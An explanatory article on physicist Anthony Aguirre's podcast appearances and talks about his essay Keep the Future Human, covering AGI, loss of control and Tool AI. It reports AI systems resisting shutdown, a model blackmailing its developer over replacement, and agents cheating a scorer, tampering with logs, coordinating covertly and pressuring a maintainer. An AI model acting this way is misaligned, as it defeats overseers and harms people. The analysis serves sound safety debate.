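# Anthony Aguirre's podcast appearances and talks on Keep the Future Human

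## The essay and the shows where Aguirre presented it

In *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the even more capable systems known as superintelligence. He wants developers to build powerful AI tools instead. After publication, he presented the argument on podcasts and in talks, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit he leads, ran a campaign under the essay's title.

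Aguirre is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has worked on cosmology, black holes and the foundations of quantum mechanics. Two of his other ventures, FLI and Metaculus, date from 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' speaker biography, *Anthony Aguirre*. FLI works on large-scale risks from technology and now chiefly on AI. Metaculus is a website where people forecast events in science and technology.

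Aguirre held many of the essay's policy views before it came out. In February 2025 AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast on AI safety, released a short conversation from a research workshop, with a full transcript. When Filan asked which policies FLI wanted, Aguirre named mandatory licensing for the most capable systems, with safety requirements that tighten as the systems grow more powerful, and a pause in AGI development until society can better manage the risk. Aguirre thought superintelligence should wait for something close to a proof of safety, which nobody can yet supply, and worried about power concentrating in a few companies, in a government, or in a network of AI systems to which people hand over more and more decisions. Unlike that conversation, the essay also defines AGI and describes what developers should build instead.

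### The essay in outline

The full essay takes two to three hours to read. Aguirre first describes the kinds of AI system, then explains why AGI might arrive soon and what could happen then, and ends with a proposal for preventing it. His premise is that AI companies are openly trying to build AGI and may succeed within years. He expects that if nobody restrains them, machines will almost inevitably replace people.

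Aguirre calls his remedy "closing the gates", by which he means deciding not to develop AGI and superintelligence and enforcing that decision. FLI uses the same image in *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the campaign's Keep the Future Human website. The proposal is less final than the phrase sounds, since in the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre leaves room to go further later, given strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

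Aguirre bases the forecast that AGI is near partly on the money and talent going into AI. Aguirre estimates that companies were already spending several times as much on AI as the Apollo program cost, and tens of times as much as the Manhattan Project cost. The forecast also rests on a table of abilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 fell short of human experts. For each ability, Aguirre estimates how likely three routes are to close the gap: enlarging current systems, combining them with known techniques, or inventing new ones. The figures are 10, 85 and 5 percent respectively for planning, and 5, 90 and 5 percent for agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. For sentience, Aguirre puts 85 percent on new techniques, but does not think AGI clearly requires it. Aguirre presents the numbers as personal predictions, so they show only how one well-informed observer saw the field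 in early 2025.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Aguirre summarized the policy measures: caps on computing power, safety standards, heavy legal liability for the most dangerous systems with exemptions for safer ones, and an international agreement that would need at least the United States and China.

### The terms

"AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, which people commonly explain as human-level AI. Aguirre objects that people's abilities differ enormously, so there is no single human level to reach. He also argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine may far exceed people at arithmetic while trailing them at something else.

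Aguirre's own reading of the letters is *autonomous general intelligence*: one system that combines three properties to a high degree.

- *Autonomy* is independence of action, the ability to carry on without human input or oversight.
- *Generality* is the breadth of subjects and tasks that a system can handle.
- *Intelligence* is competence at mental tasks.

Machines have had one or two of the three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, for some time. A self-driving car is quite autonomous but has little generality, and a chatbot is general but does little until a user asks. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that only humans combined all three. On Clearer Thinking, he said that engineers had largely solved generality and that the remaining problem was autonomy in systems that are also intelligent and general.

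The essay also defines AGI by grades of capability. "Full" AGI can do essentially all human mental work at or above the level of the best experts, which no single person can. Below it are "partial" AGI, a general system that matches experts at most tasks, and "weak" AGI, a general system that matches typical professionals, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5. A system could have a good deal of all three properties and still fall well short of full AGI. In conversation Aguirre mostly relies on the properties, which describe the sort of machine that worries him, rather than on how capable it is.

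Aguirre uses *superintelligence* to mean AI that goes beyond full AGI and outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. His bare minimum is a large number of AGIs that are each better than the top human expert, run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

Aguirre calls the alternative *Tool AI*, meaning AI that has at most two of the three properties at full strength and stays under human direction. One of his favorite examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it beats any human at that task and can do little else.

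Much of Aguirre's case depends on distinguishing *control* from *alignment*. People control a system if they can understand what it is doing, redirect it, limit it and switch it off. A system is aligned if its goals fit what people want or what is good for them, whether or not anyone controls it. Aguirre told Greenberg that parents are aligned with their children but not under their control, and that an employee may follow a chief executive's orders while disagreeing with all of them. He draws this line more sharply in the interview than in the essay, where he counts both an AI that simply obeys its user and an AI that pursues the common good on its own account as types of aligned system.

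*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Specialists count it in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. In the essay, Aguirre estimates that training models such as GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to match that. Running a trained model also takes compute, and Aguirre estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second were enough for such a model to process text at human speed. Newer models can use extra compute to work through a hard question before they answer, which often improves the answer. This is one reason Aguirre wants limits on running systems as well as on training them.

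### The interviews and their settings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the first interview, *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), on its own podcast. The host, Gus Docker, talked with Aguirre, FLI's director, about an essay that FLI was promoting. The only written record is a description and a list of chapters with start times. Four consecutive chapters, on government coordination, international coordination, monitoring training runs and the effect of reasoning models on compute governance, fill about 30 of the 81 minutes. The chapter "Tool AI instead of AGI" lasts six minutes. The timings give a fair idea of what the two discussed but don't show how well Aguirre answered.

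To promote the campaign, FLI approached *For Humanity*, John Sherman's podcast about the danger that AI poses to human survival. There too, Aguirre spoke to an audience that already took the danger seriously.

Aguirre met more skepticism on *Intelligent Machines*, a weekly program on the technology network TWiT. The hosts had no stake in the campaign. Paris Martineau doubted that technology companies could build superintelligence at all, and Leo Laporte asked why such a system would threaten anyone. According to TWiT's episode listing, *Flippin' the Bird* (2025), the program ran for almost four hours and also covered Nvidia's annual keynote, Hollywood's fight over copyright and an auction of the old Twitter sign.

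TWiT published a detailed summary of that exchange, *Beyond Tool AI*, labeled "AI-created, human-edited". It has many sentences in quotation marks, but without a transcript to check them against, they are a safer guide to what Aguirre argued than to his exact words. One breaks off in the middle ("It's not something that I can't do like..."), which looks more like automatic transcription of real speech than invention. That makes the other quotations slightly more credible, but it does not rule out errors or show what the summary leaves out.

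*Clearer Thinking* is by far the best documented of the shows because it has a full transcript. Greenberg's podcast is about ideas in general, and the conversation also covered entropy, prediction markets and whether we live in a simulation. Aguirre brought up the essay by name when Greenberg asked what regulation should look like. The interview is therefore more a discussion of Aguirre's views than a presentation of the text. The transcript also shows exactly how a host pressed an objection. Greenberg asked, for example, what Aguirre would tell a listener who suspects that more powerful models will be *easier* to control.

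Aguirre had two conversations with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of future technology. *Will AI replace us or help us thrive?* is an interview that serves as a guest lecture for a free online course on shaping positive futures with AI. Its published description contrasts "Tool AI" with "Replacement AI". Little more than the title is available for the second conversation, *Anthony Aguirre on Tools or Agents?*. Aguirre also appeared on *Big Technology*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast about the technology industry.

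Aguirre returned to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast fourteen months after the first interview. That episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), covers a later series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, so it is better evidence of how his argument developed than of how he first presented it. In the show notes, FLI describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, a wider set of concerns than AGI alone.

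| Date | Show and host | Length | Announced subject | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | 81 min | The new essay | Description, chapter list |
| 19 March 2025 | *Intelligent Machines* 811, Leo Laporte, Paris Martineau and Jeff Jarvis | 3 h 59 min (whole program) | Interview with Aguirre, then AI news | Detailed summary by TWiT, partly AI-made |
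| Date not established | *For Humanity* 62, John Sherman | Not established | The campaign | Description |
| 9 May 2025 | Existential Hope Podcast, Foresight Institute | 27 min | Tool AI and Replacement AI | Description |
| 31 July 2025 | Clearer Thinking 273, Spencer Greenberg | Not stated | Autonomy against control | Full transcript |
| 13 August 2025 (provisional) | *Big Technology*, Alex Kantrowitz | 56 min (provisional) | Not established | Description |
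| 22 August 2025 (provisional) | Existential Hope, Foresight Institute | 47 min (provisional) | "Tools or Agents?" | Title |
| 11 May 2026 | Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker | 96 min | *A Better Path for AI* | Show notes, chapter list |

### Talks before and after

Some of the material is older than the essay. Aguirre (2024) told the history of AI in a March 2024 slide talk, *Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development*, probably given at a conference of Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy center at the University of Colorado. One slide describes the decades up to about 2015 with the words "AI does not really work". The next period, to about 2021, has the caption "narrow AI is solved", and its illustrations include the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL-E. Sixteen months later, Aguirre told Greenberg the same history and added a stage for general systems,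 which had arrived, and another for autonomous systems, which companies were trying to build.

The program for the South by Southwest festival in Austin lists a public conversation on 13 March 2026 between Aguirre and Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist best known as a critic of social media. The entry, SXSW's *How We Could Lose Control* (2025), gives the theme as how people could lose control over AI. By then Aguirre had published another essay on that subject, *Control Inversion*.

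FLI also used the essay's title, Keep The Future Human, as the name of a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, where Aguirre was a participant. The draft statement for the meeting, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. It also has sections on children, family life, privacy and monopoly. The listed participants ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

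## Why Aguirre says AGI could not be kept under control

In the interviews, Aguirre argued that AGI is coming, that people cannot properly supervise a highly autonomous system, that supervision gets harder as systems become more capable, and that nobody can rely on alignment to make up for poor supervision. Leo Laporte and Paris Martineau questioned parts of this argument on *Intelligent Machines*. The record of that episode is TWiT's summary, which was partly written by AI. Spencer Greenberg questioned more of the argument on *Clearer Thinking*, which published a transcript.

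Aguirre makes his firmest claims about superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human he grants that AGI at roughly human level might be manageable, since society already more or less manages many clever, independent people. But he doesn't expect AI to stay at that level, because competition would push developers further and AGI could design improved versions of itself. His case against AGI therefore depends partly on how hard it would be to stop at human level.

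### Whether AGI is coming

Aguirre put the chance of autonomous general intelligence at "nearly 100%" on current research trends when he appeared on *Intelligent Machines*. TWiT's summary gives no date for this figure. The essay gives more cautious estimates with dates, citing forecasters with good records who saw a 25 percent chance of AGI within one to two years and 50 percent within two to five.

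Aguirre gave the high number because engineers already have a method that works well for producing agents that pursue goals. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. He cited self-driving cars and AlphaGo as existing examples of autonomy in a narrow field.

Martineau doubted that technology companies could build superintelligence. Aguirre answered that they had put more money and talent into the attempt than had gone into any other endeavor, and that AI kept improving on every measure. Heavy investment shows that companies expect to succeed, but they could still fail, and a steady trend can level off. Still, specialists outside FLI also expect rapid progress. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, said in June 2026 that full superintelligence could arrive within two to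 three years, according to Reed's (2026) introduction to the interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### Autonomy and supervision

Greenberg began by asking whether anyone could make a safe superintelligent AI. Aguirre replied, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not," and distinguished safety from control. He said a superintelligence might keep people safe as parents do their children, without taking orders from them, but he thought most people want an AI that does what they tell it to. He called autonomy and control "almost antithetical" because autonomy means acting without human input, which control requires.

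Greenberg then asked why high intelligence should lead to loss of control, since a genie in a story is immensely powerful and still obeys whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre asked him to imagine a person who thinks and moves a thousand times faster than everyone else. If that person doesn't want to be controlled, even the United States government can't control them. A willing person is hard to control too. Suppose the boss orders a new fusion reactor and the worker needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. One minute of the boss's time is nearly 17 hours of the worker's, so the worker will probably settle this question and later ones alone.

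This answers only part of the objection. The genie in Aguirre's reply can still obey perfectly, but its owner controls little beyond the wording of the wish.

Aguirre has used several versions of the comparison. In the essay, a chief executive tries to run a company that operates a hundred times faster than the executive does, and a fern tries to control General Motors. In the later paper *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligence would take power away from the people who build it, the company runs fifty times faster than the chief executive, so eight hours of sleep for the executive is 400 hours for the company, or ten working weeks. Import AI, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic, called the analogy "quite persuasive" and noted that even well-meaning staff would start to make decisions without such a boss.

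The essay also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Aguirre's paraphrase is roughly that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. However, a controller only has to deal with the variations that matter for its purpose. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. People who only wanted to keep a superintelligence from doing certain things might need far fewer knobs than Aguirre's paraphrase implies, although they would have to know which things to rule out.

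A supervisor also doesn't have to approve every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change. Aguirre told Greenberg that a system that must keep asking for feedback runs at its user's speed. Developers could therefore keep more control by accepting slower, less useful systems.

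In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that competition will stop people from keeping control of AGI. A chief executive or general whose rivals let AGI make decisions would lose too much by waiting, and the human role eventually shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". This is a plausible forecast about companies and armies, but it is a different claim from saying that control is technically impossible.

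An off switch is a limited safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, for instance when an agent has already done something irreversible. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment, describes how an agent can avoid shutdown even while obeying every request from a person who asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. The agent can make itself indispensable, so that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on.

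### An AI told to make money overnight

For an example closer to existing technology, Greenberg imagined giving the best language model of the day access to his email, bank account and Twitter, telling it to find a way to make him money, and going to sleep. By morning it might have done 20,000 things, and he asked how he would check whether he was comfortable with them. At ten seconds per action, the review would take about 56 hours.

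Aguirre thought the system would almost certainly have done something its owner disliked. The instruction specifies one thing to increase and leaves everything else open, including whether to break the law or get the owner into trouble. He described two ways to prevent this. The system could know the owner's preferences in great detail and act on them, which would mean solving alignment very well. Or the owner could control the system by watching it work, redirecting it and stopping it in time, but an owner who is asleep can't do that.

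Limited permissions would help a lot. If the owner gave the system a separate account holding 200 dollars and let it draft emails but not send them, both the possible damage and the possible profit would be small.

Greenberg added that even a perfect match with the owner's values would not be enough, since the owner might not mind hurting others. Aguirre agreed that alignment always raises the question of whom to align the system with. He pointed to impossibility results showing that no method of combining many people's preferences satisfies all the requirements that people would reasonably place on it.

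### Whether greater capability makes control easier

Greenberg suggested that more powerful models might be easier to control because they can better anticipate what people value. Aguirre agreed that they understand people better but saw less reason to think they care. The essay compares such models to a psychopath who knows what others consider right and can act accordingly when useful, but doesn't care about what is right.

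Aguirre expects AGI to have *instrumental goals* rather than to care. These are aims a system adopts because they help with almost any other aim. According to TWiT's summary, he explained them to Laporte using computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. For similar reasons, a system would also have reason to gather resources and power. Aguirre told Greenberg that a capable system would first try to talk its user out of shutting it down and, if that failed, try to copy itself elsewhere.

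Aguirre's main evidence was a test in Anthropic's latest model card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. When the model learned of a plan to replace it, it eventually tried to blackmail the developer. Aguirre said earlier systems had not done this because they weren't smart enough to think of it. A single test shows that a model can behave this way under certain conditions, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

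The theory has conditions too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a capable system benefits from making human overrides less likely if it treats its goal as settled, if the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto, and if the system sees nothing to learn from being overruled. A system that took an override as a sign of its own mistake would have a reason to accept one. Developers would have to build in that attitude and verify it, but the possibility makes "any goal" too broad. *The Veto Variable* also finds that a goal of promoting human welfare is not enough, because a system with that goal would have no reason to destroy people but could still gain by persuading them never to use their veto.

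Aguirre conceded to Greenberg that more capable models seem to have more coherent ethical outlooks, and he hoped that these might settle around principles compatible with human well-being. He was much less hopeful that control would become easier.

### What happened in 2026

Events since the interviews give Aguirre's worries some support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organization. Within four hours the agents developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, though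 they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

According to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between July 7 and 13. Their account is therefore probably incomplete. Their findings fit Aguirre's view that systems built to maximize something will find ways to do it that nobody intended. They also resemble a worry he raised a year earlier, after Greenberg described experiments in which Anthropic's models talked to each other at length and ended up exchanging strange symbols. Aguirre wondered what thousands of such systems would do if they talked to one another for weeks at fifty times human speed. The case is weak evidence for a survival drive, because the agents were trying to get their cheats past the scoring system. It is stronger evidence for what he told Greenberg about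 autonomous systems going off and doing their own thing, since the agents organized and sustained a project that nobody had assigned to them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an incident of its own later that month. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the problems emerged in tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. In a technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

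Willison notes that the models ran with their safety filters turned off, so the count is weak evidence of how often released products would behave this way. Neither incident by itself shows that control gets harder as models improve. That would require a comparison with weaker models in the same tests.

Human error contributed to some cases. Anthropic described four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A scan of Anthropic's transcripts found no other cases as severe.

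### Why alignment may not be enough

According to TWiT, Aguirre told Laporte that humanity can choose not to build autonomous general intelligence, build it and keep it under strict control, or build it without control and make sure its values match ours. "We know how to not build them," he said, but he thought nobody knew how to do either of the other two.

On Clearer Thinking, Aguirre praised reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which many people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The ratings reflect many complicated preferences, so training on them discourages rudeness, flattery and wrong answers at the same time. Aguirre called the resulting models a "sweet spot" but said almost everyone agrees that the method will not be enough for much more powerful systems.

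For those systems, his best hope is that some moral principles attract any sufficiently thoughtful mind. Humans evolved to see insects as a snack or a danger, but some people now care about insect welfare. A superintelligence might likewise come to think that living things should live and that their preferences matter. Aguirre called the probability of this relatively low, though not extremely low.

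Greenberg asked whether Aguirre saw a promising way to steer AI toward such a morality. "No, I don't, actually," Aguirre said. He expects a society of AI systems to go through the equivalent of thousands of years of cultural change in a short time, and doubts that its starting values would determine where it ended up. As a comparison, he asked whether the survival of one more work by Plato would have made the Third Reich more or less likely, a question nobody can answer. He thought millions of AGIs running fifty times faster than humans would be just as unpredictable, even without self-improvement.

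This is in tension with his argument from instrumental goals. Theorists usually count *goal-content integrity* among these goals, meaning that a system tends to protect its present goals because it would stop working toward them if they changed. If AI systems have that tendency, good starting values might last longer than human traditions do. Aguirre could reply that the values of a population of competing systems may drift even if each system resists change. But then the outcome depends on how developers set up and maintain the population, which they can at least partly design.

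### Impossible or unsolved

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) states flatly that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Aguirre comes close to this claim in *Keep the Future Human*, writing that the uncontrollability of superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He explains in a footnote that he chose "approaches" because the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and because he hopes that someone might build a general intelligence with provable safety properties by entirely different methods. *Control Inversion* makes a similar concession but adds that the attempt would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

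Part of the difficulty is the idea of control itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) says that a superintelligence that submits to correction is accepting limits it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values them, control has become alignment again. The paper also says a system might conclude by its own reasoning that keeping human trust is worthwhile, but calls it doubtful that this would last, since even human emergency powers tend to expand.

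Reed reports that Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. Aguirre's podcast arguments support about the same conclusion. They show that control is unsolved and give good reasons to expect it to be very hard. That is enough to justify great caution about building superintelligence, so limiting his claim to that would weaken his case very little.

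The difference matters for his reply when Greenberg asked whether one person might control an extremely powerful AI and use it to take over the world. Aguirre thought this unlikely, though he didn't rule it out. He argued that an owner probably couldn't control an AI strong enough to overwhelm everyone else, and that an AI the owner could control would probably be too weak to overcome a large and complicated world. But if control is unsolved rather than impossible, researchers might solve it, and his argument would no longer hold. An owner might also need much less than total superiority to take over a single country.

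### The core fear

When Greenberg asked about his biggest fear, Aguirre named the present course of things, in which companies and governments optimize simple quantities such as attention, revenue and GDP, and AI makes the optimization far more powerful. Not building AGI wouldn't remove this danger because, as he said, the economy already works this way. He also worries about a rogue superintelligence.

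Greenberg connected the fear to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people make it their goal. Sales staff rewarded for revenue may raise revenue without raising profit, and the best strategy for an AI playing Tetris turned out to be pausing the game. Aguirre's example was scientists who try to inflate their citation counts because employers look at them.

He also gave a more general argument. The world can vary in an enormous number of ways, and people would want to live in only a tiny part of the possibilities. Pushing hard in any one direction almost always leads out of that part. If going north leads to famine and someone blocks the way north, a capable optimizer goes northeast. Greenberg said that maximizing *x* alone means giving up any amount of *y* for a little more *x*. Aguirre replied that adding *y* to the goal protects *y* but leaves *z* unprotected.

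The argument is convincing for a system that never stops pursuing its goal, but it applies less to one that stops when a result is good enough or that has a small budget.

Greenberg asked for concrete examples, and Aguirre gave four. In most of them, the AI could be doing what its operators intend, so better control would not prevent the harm.

- *War.* Rival countries or companies race to build powerful AI, one side becomes frightened enough to sabotage the other's project, and the conflict escalates, for example between the United States and China.
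- *Degraded information.* AI systems optimized for engagement become more addictive and manipulative than social media, and people find it harder to tell what is true.
- *Surveillance and manipulation.* Watching a hundred million people closely by hand would take tens of millions of others. AI could do the work instead and help a repressive state to last.
- *Mass-casualty misuse.* Very few people want to release a virus or a chemical weapon, but AI gives more and more people the means. Aguirre cited Anthropic's decision to put its new model in its highest risk category so far, which concerns material help with weapons of mass destruction. He did not expect a disaster as soon as such a capability went online, only that one would come eventually if the number of people who had it kept growing.

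## Tool AI as the alternative to AGI

In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on what to do instead of building AGI, Aguirre asks whether turning down AGI means giving up the promise of AI, and writes that at some level the answer is "a simple no". He expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry. Under a cap on compute, smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialized hardware, and software companies would work on making those models better and more varied instead of bigger. He also suggests that start-ups would probably have more room than they do now. This is a forecast, and some investors now funding AI are betting on AGI and might not put the same money into better tools.

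### Three systems that each lack something

Aguirre gave his clearest account of Tool AI on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he described three systems that are each strong in some of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) and weak in others.

AlphaFold is extremely capable and very narrow. It predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had struggled with for decades. Aguirre called himself "a super fan of narrow, powerful AI for scientific discovery" and also mentioned DeepMind's systems for Go, weather and materials. These successes depend on a condition he stated earlier in the interview: engineers can train a narrow system to do almost anything if they can find the right measure of success. Protein shapes meet that condition because laboratories had already worked out many of them by experiment and could score predictions against them, whereas it is much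 harder to score a diplomatic strategy or a school.

A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy without being very intelligent or general. It is the least clear-cut of Aguirre's examples, because he had also told Greenberg that driving turned out to be less narrow than it looks and that its reward is hard to define. A car needs some of the generality it is supposed to lack to cope with roadworks, cyclists and a police officer waving it through a red light. The car is acceptable mostly because it can only drive.

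The third system is a personal assistant, which is general but only modestly intelligent. Aguirre said it might be "a little bit autonomous". Most people would pay for an assistant that can cancel appointments, even though one that can only suggest them is safer.

Aguirre would also combine systems, using general ones that are neither superintelligent nor very autonomous to guide narrow ones that do the difficult specialized work. In drug research, for instance, a general assistant could run AlphaFold to help answer a chemist's question and then explain the result, and the chemist would decide what to test.

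*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar position from post-growth economics, which looks for ways to live well without constant economic growth. It favors specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems because, in its view, these extend human agency, while systems that make decisions for people replace it. It too uses AlphaFold as its example of what AI can do for science without acting as an agent. AlphaFold is a good example, but the case for Tool AI would be stronger with more comparable successes in fields without such a clear measure of success.

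### Starting from the problem

Aguirre told Greenberg that AI companies work in the wrong order, first trying to build one system that can do everything without people and then looking for problems to apply it to. Someone who wants help with a calendar therefore gets a system that also has the expertise of a virologist, a nuclear physicist and a prize-winning mathematician.

Aguirre prefers a problem-first approach. Developers would start with a task, ask how much intelligence, generality and autonomy it requires, and build a system with only that much. "You don't need Einstein to pick your recipes," he said. The approach is partly about safety. A calendar assistant without virology knowledge can't help anyone make a virus, so its developer doesn't have to guard against that misuse.

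Aguirre conceded that developers may not always have this choice. It would probably be hard to build a system that writes poetry but can't write essays or do other things language models do, because the skill seems to depend on general ability. For some tasks, the best way to get a skill may be to build a general system and tell it to use that skill. By contrast, he thought AlphaFold's abilities would be really hard to get out of a language model, although versions of such systems use the same underlying design, the transformer.

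The concession about poetry probably extends to legal advice, teaching and programming, which also require a system to understand what people mean. If those tasks depend on general ability too, much of the Tool AI economy would run on general models. Those models could still qualify as tools, since Aguirre's definition allows two of the three properties at full strength, but only low autonomy would then separate them from AGI. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to add afterwards. In Greenberg's example of the AI that makes money overnight, the owner only connects an existing model to a few accounts.

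### Why companies would build something else

Greenberg's main objection was commercial. He said companies are rushing to make AI as general, intelligent and autonomous as possible, probably because AI with all three properties can earn them more. He asked how anyone could make the problem-first approach happen.

"This is not going to happen by itself," Aguirre said, and he agreed that markets mostly push against it. The one exception he saw was that customers have a reason not to use the largest model "for every little thing", because energy and computing cost money. Companies had already released lighter and faster models, and he guessed that more specialized ones would follow, although few had appeared by then.

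Running costs favor smaller models, but not less autonomous ones. A small, cheap model can work as an agent, and its low price makes it easier to run many copies at once. A company also saves a supervisor's wages by letting the system work alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might move from human-level to superhuman ability, describes two designs that might be safer. "Oracles" answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, and "myopic" systems optimize only for immediate rewards, so they have less reason to gather resources or protect themselves. The report accepts that superhuman performance may not strictly require agents, but it expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because economic and practical pressure drives companies to reduce human oversight.

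Aguirre answered that governments have to act. He said that almost every other industry with a strong effect on the physical world has standards and oversight bodies, with social media one of the few exceptions. He also admitted that AI companies have become so large and powerful that governments find it hard to do their normal job. His proposals for changing the incentives rely mainly on liability, with exemptions for safer systems. His own account of the market gives little reason to expect Tool AI to win without a policy of this kind.

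### Tool AI at the Foresight Institute

According to the Foresight Institute, Aguirre's guest lecture covered how the contrast between Tool AI and "Replacement AI" could inform policy and strategy, and the roles of capability, agency and autonomy in AI development. Using "Replacement AI" instead of "AGI" shifts the emphasis from what a machine can do to what happens to the people who did the work before. Listeners can judge that without an opinion on machine intelligence.

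The institute then examined Tool AI at more length in AI Pathways, which the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* dates to August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for the project. In the Tool AI scenario, society gets many of the benefits associated with AGI from powerful systems with limited agency. In the d/acc (decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration) scenario, many local groups develop technologies that protect people and help them coordinate. The Future of Life Institute listed trade-offs between safety and speed, and ways to combine the two scenarios, among the topics of Erkers's appearance on its podcast.

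Aguirre was one of thirteen people who contributed interviews or feedback to the Tool AI scenario. Others worked at Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, but the Foresight Institute warned in its launch post that contributors did not necessarily endorse the result. Foresight staff also recorded a podcast episode in which they asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario, including its incentives, use of liability and plausibility. This is probably the episode published as *Anthony Aguirre on Tools or Agents?*. The questions suggest that Foresight saw the same weak point as Greenberg.

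A reader commenting on the launch post was surprised by the scenario's finding that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". In the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents, though the reader acknowledged that the question implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps the option of developing AGI later, when society is better prepared, and that they might have answered differently about a future "locked in forever".

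Neither group is a representative sample, so the numbers are weak evidence of general opinion. But the exchange fits Aguirre's position fairly well, since the essay also allows for going further later. Such a pause is easier to defend than a permanent limit on what people may build.

### From AGI to the race to replace people

By 2026 Aguirre was presenting AGI as one part of a larger problem. The Future of Life Institute's New Orleans declaration of January 2026 opens by describing a "race to replace", in which AI replaces people first as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in institutions that answer to nobody. Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting. A report on the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog, also titled Keep the Future Human, describes him as excited about a "pro-human" future for AI and says he told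 participants that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated.

His essay series *A Better Path for AI* followed in May. In the show notes for the episode about it, the Future of Life Institute warns that the races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence can concentrate power and undermine human agency. Aguirre instead proposes purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, along with liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system and international cooperation. The episode's chapter on "pro-human tool AI" lasts about 13 minutes, roughly twice as long as the chapter on Tool AI in the first FLI interview.

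Aguirre's emphasis has changed more than his beliefs. The core fear he described to Greenberg in 2025 already went beyond AGI. But the wider list of dangers doesn't fit well with his three properties. A companion chatbot designed to make lonely people dependent on it is general and perhaps quite intelligent, but it has little autonomy, so it could count as Tool AI by the essay's definition even though it is a plain example of the race for attachment. To exclude it, Aguirre has to ask what a system is for and whose interests it serves. He seems to be attempting this with the terms "purpose-built" and "meaningful human control", though both are harder to measure than compute.

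The blog Donline (2026) reposted what appears to be FLI's launch notice for the series, dated a day after the episode. The notice promises four things:

- a framework linking autonomy to responsibility, which would give companies a market incentive to build controllable tools instead of autonomous agents
- a system of assurance with stricter oversight for more capable and riskier systems
- controls on compute that block the path to superintelligence and leave other development open
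- a picture of Tool AI as capable, "economically competitive" and under genuine human control

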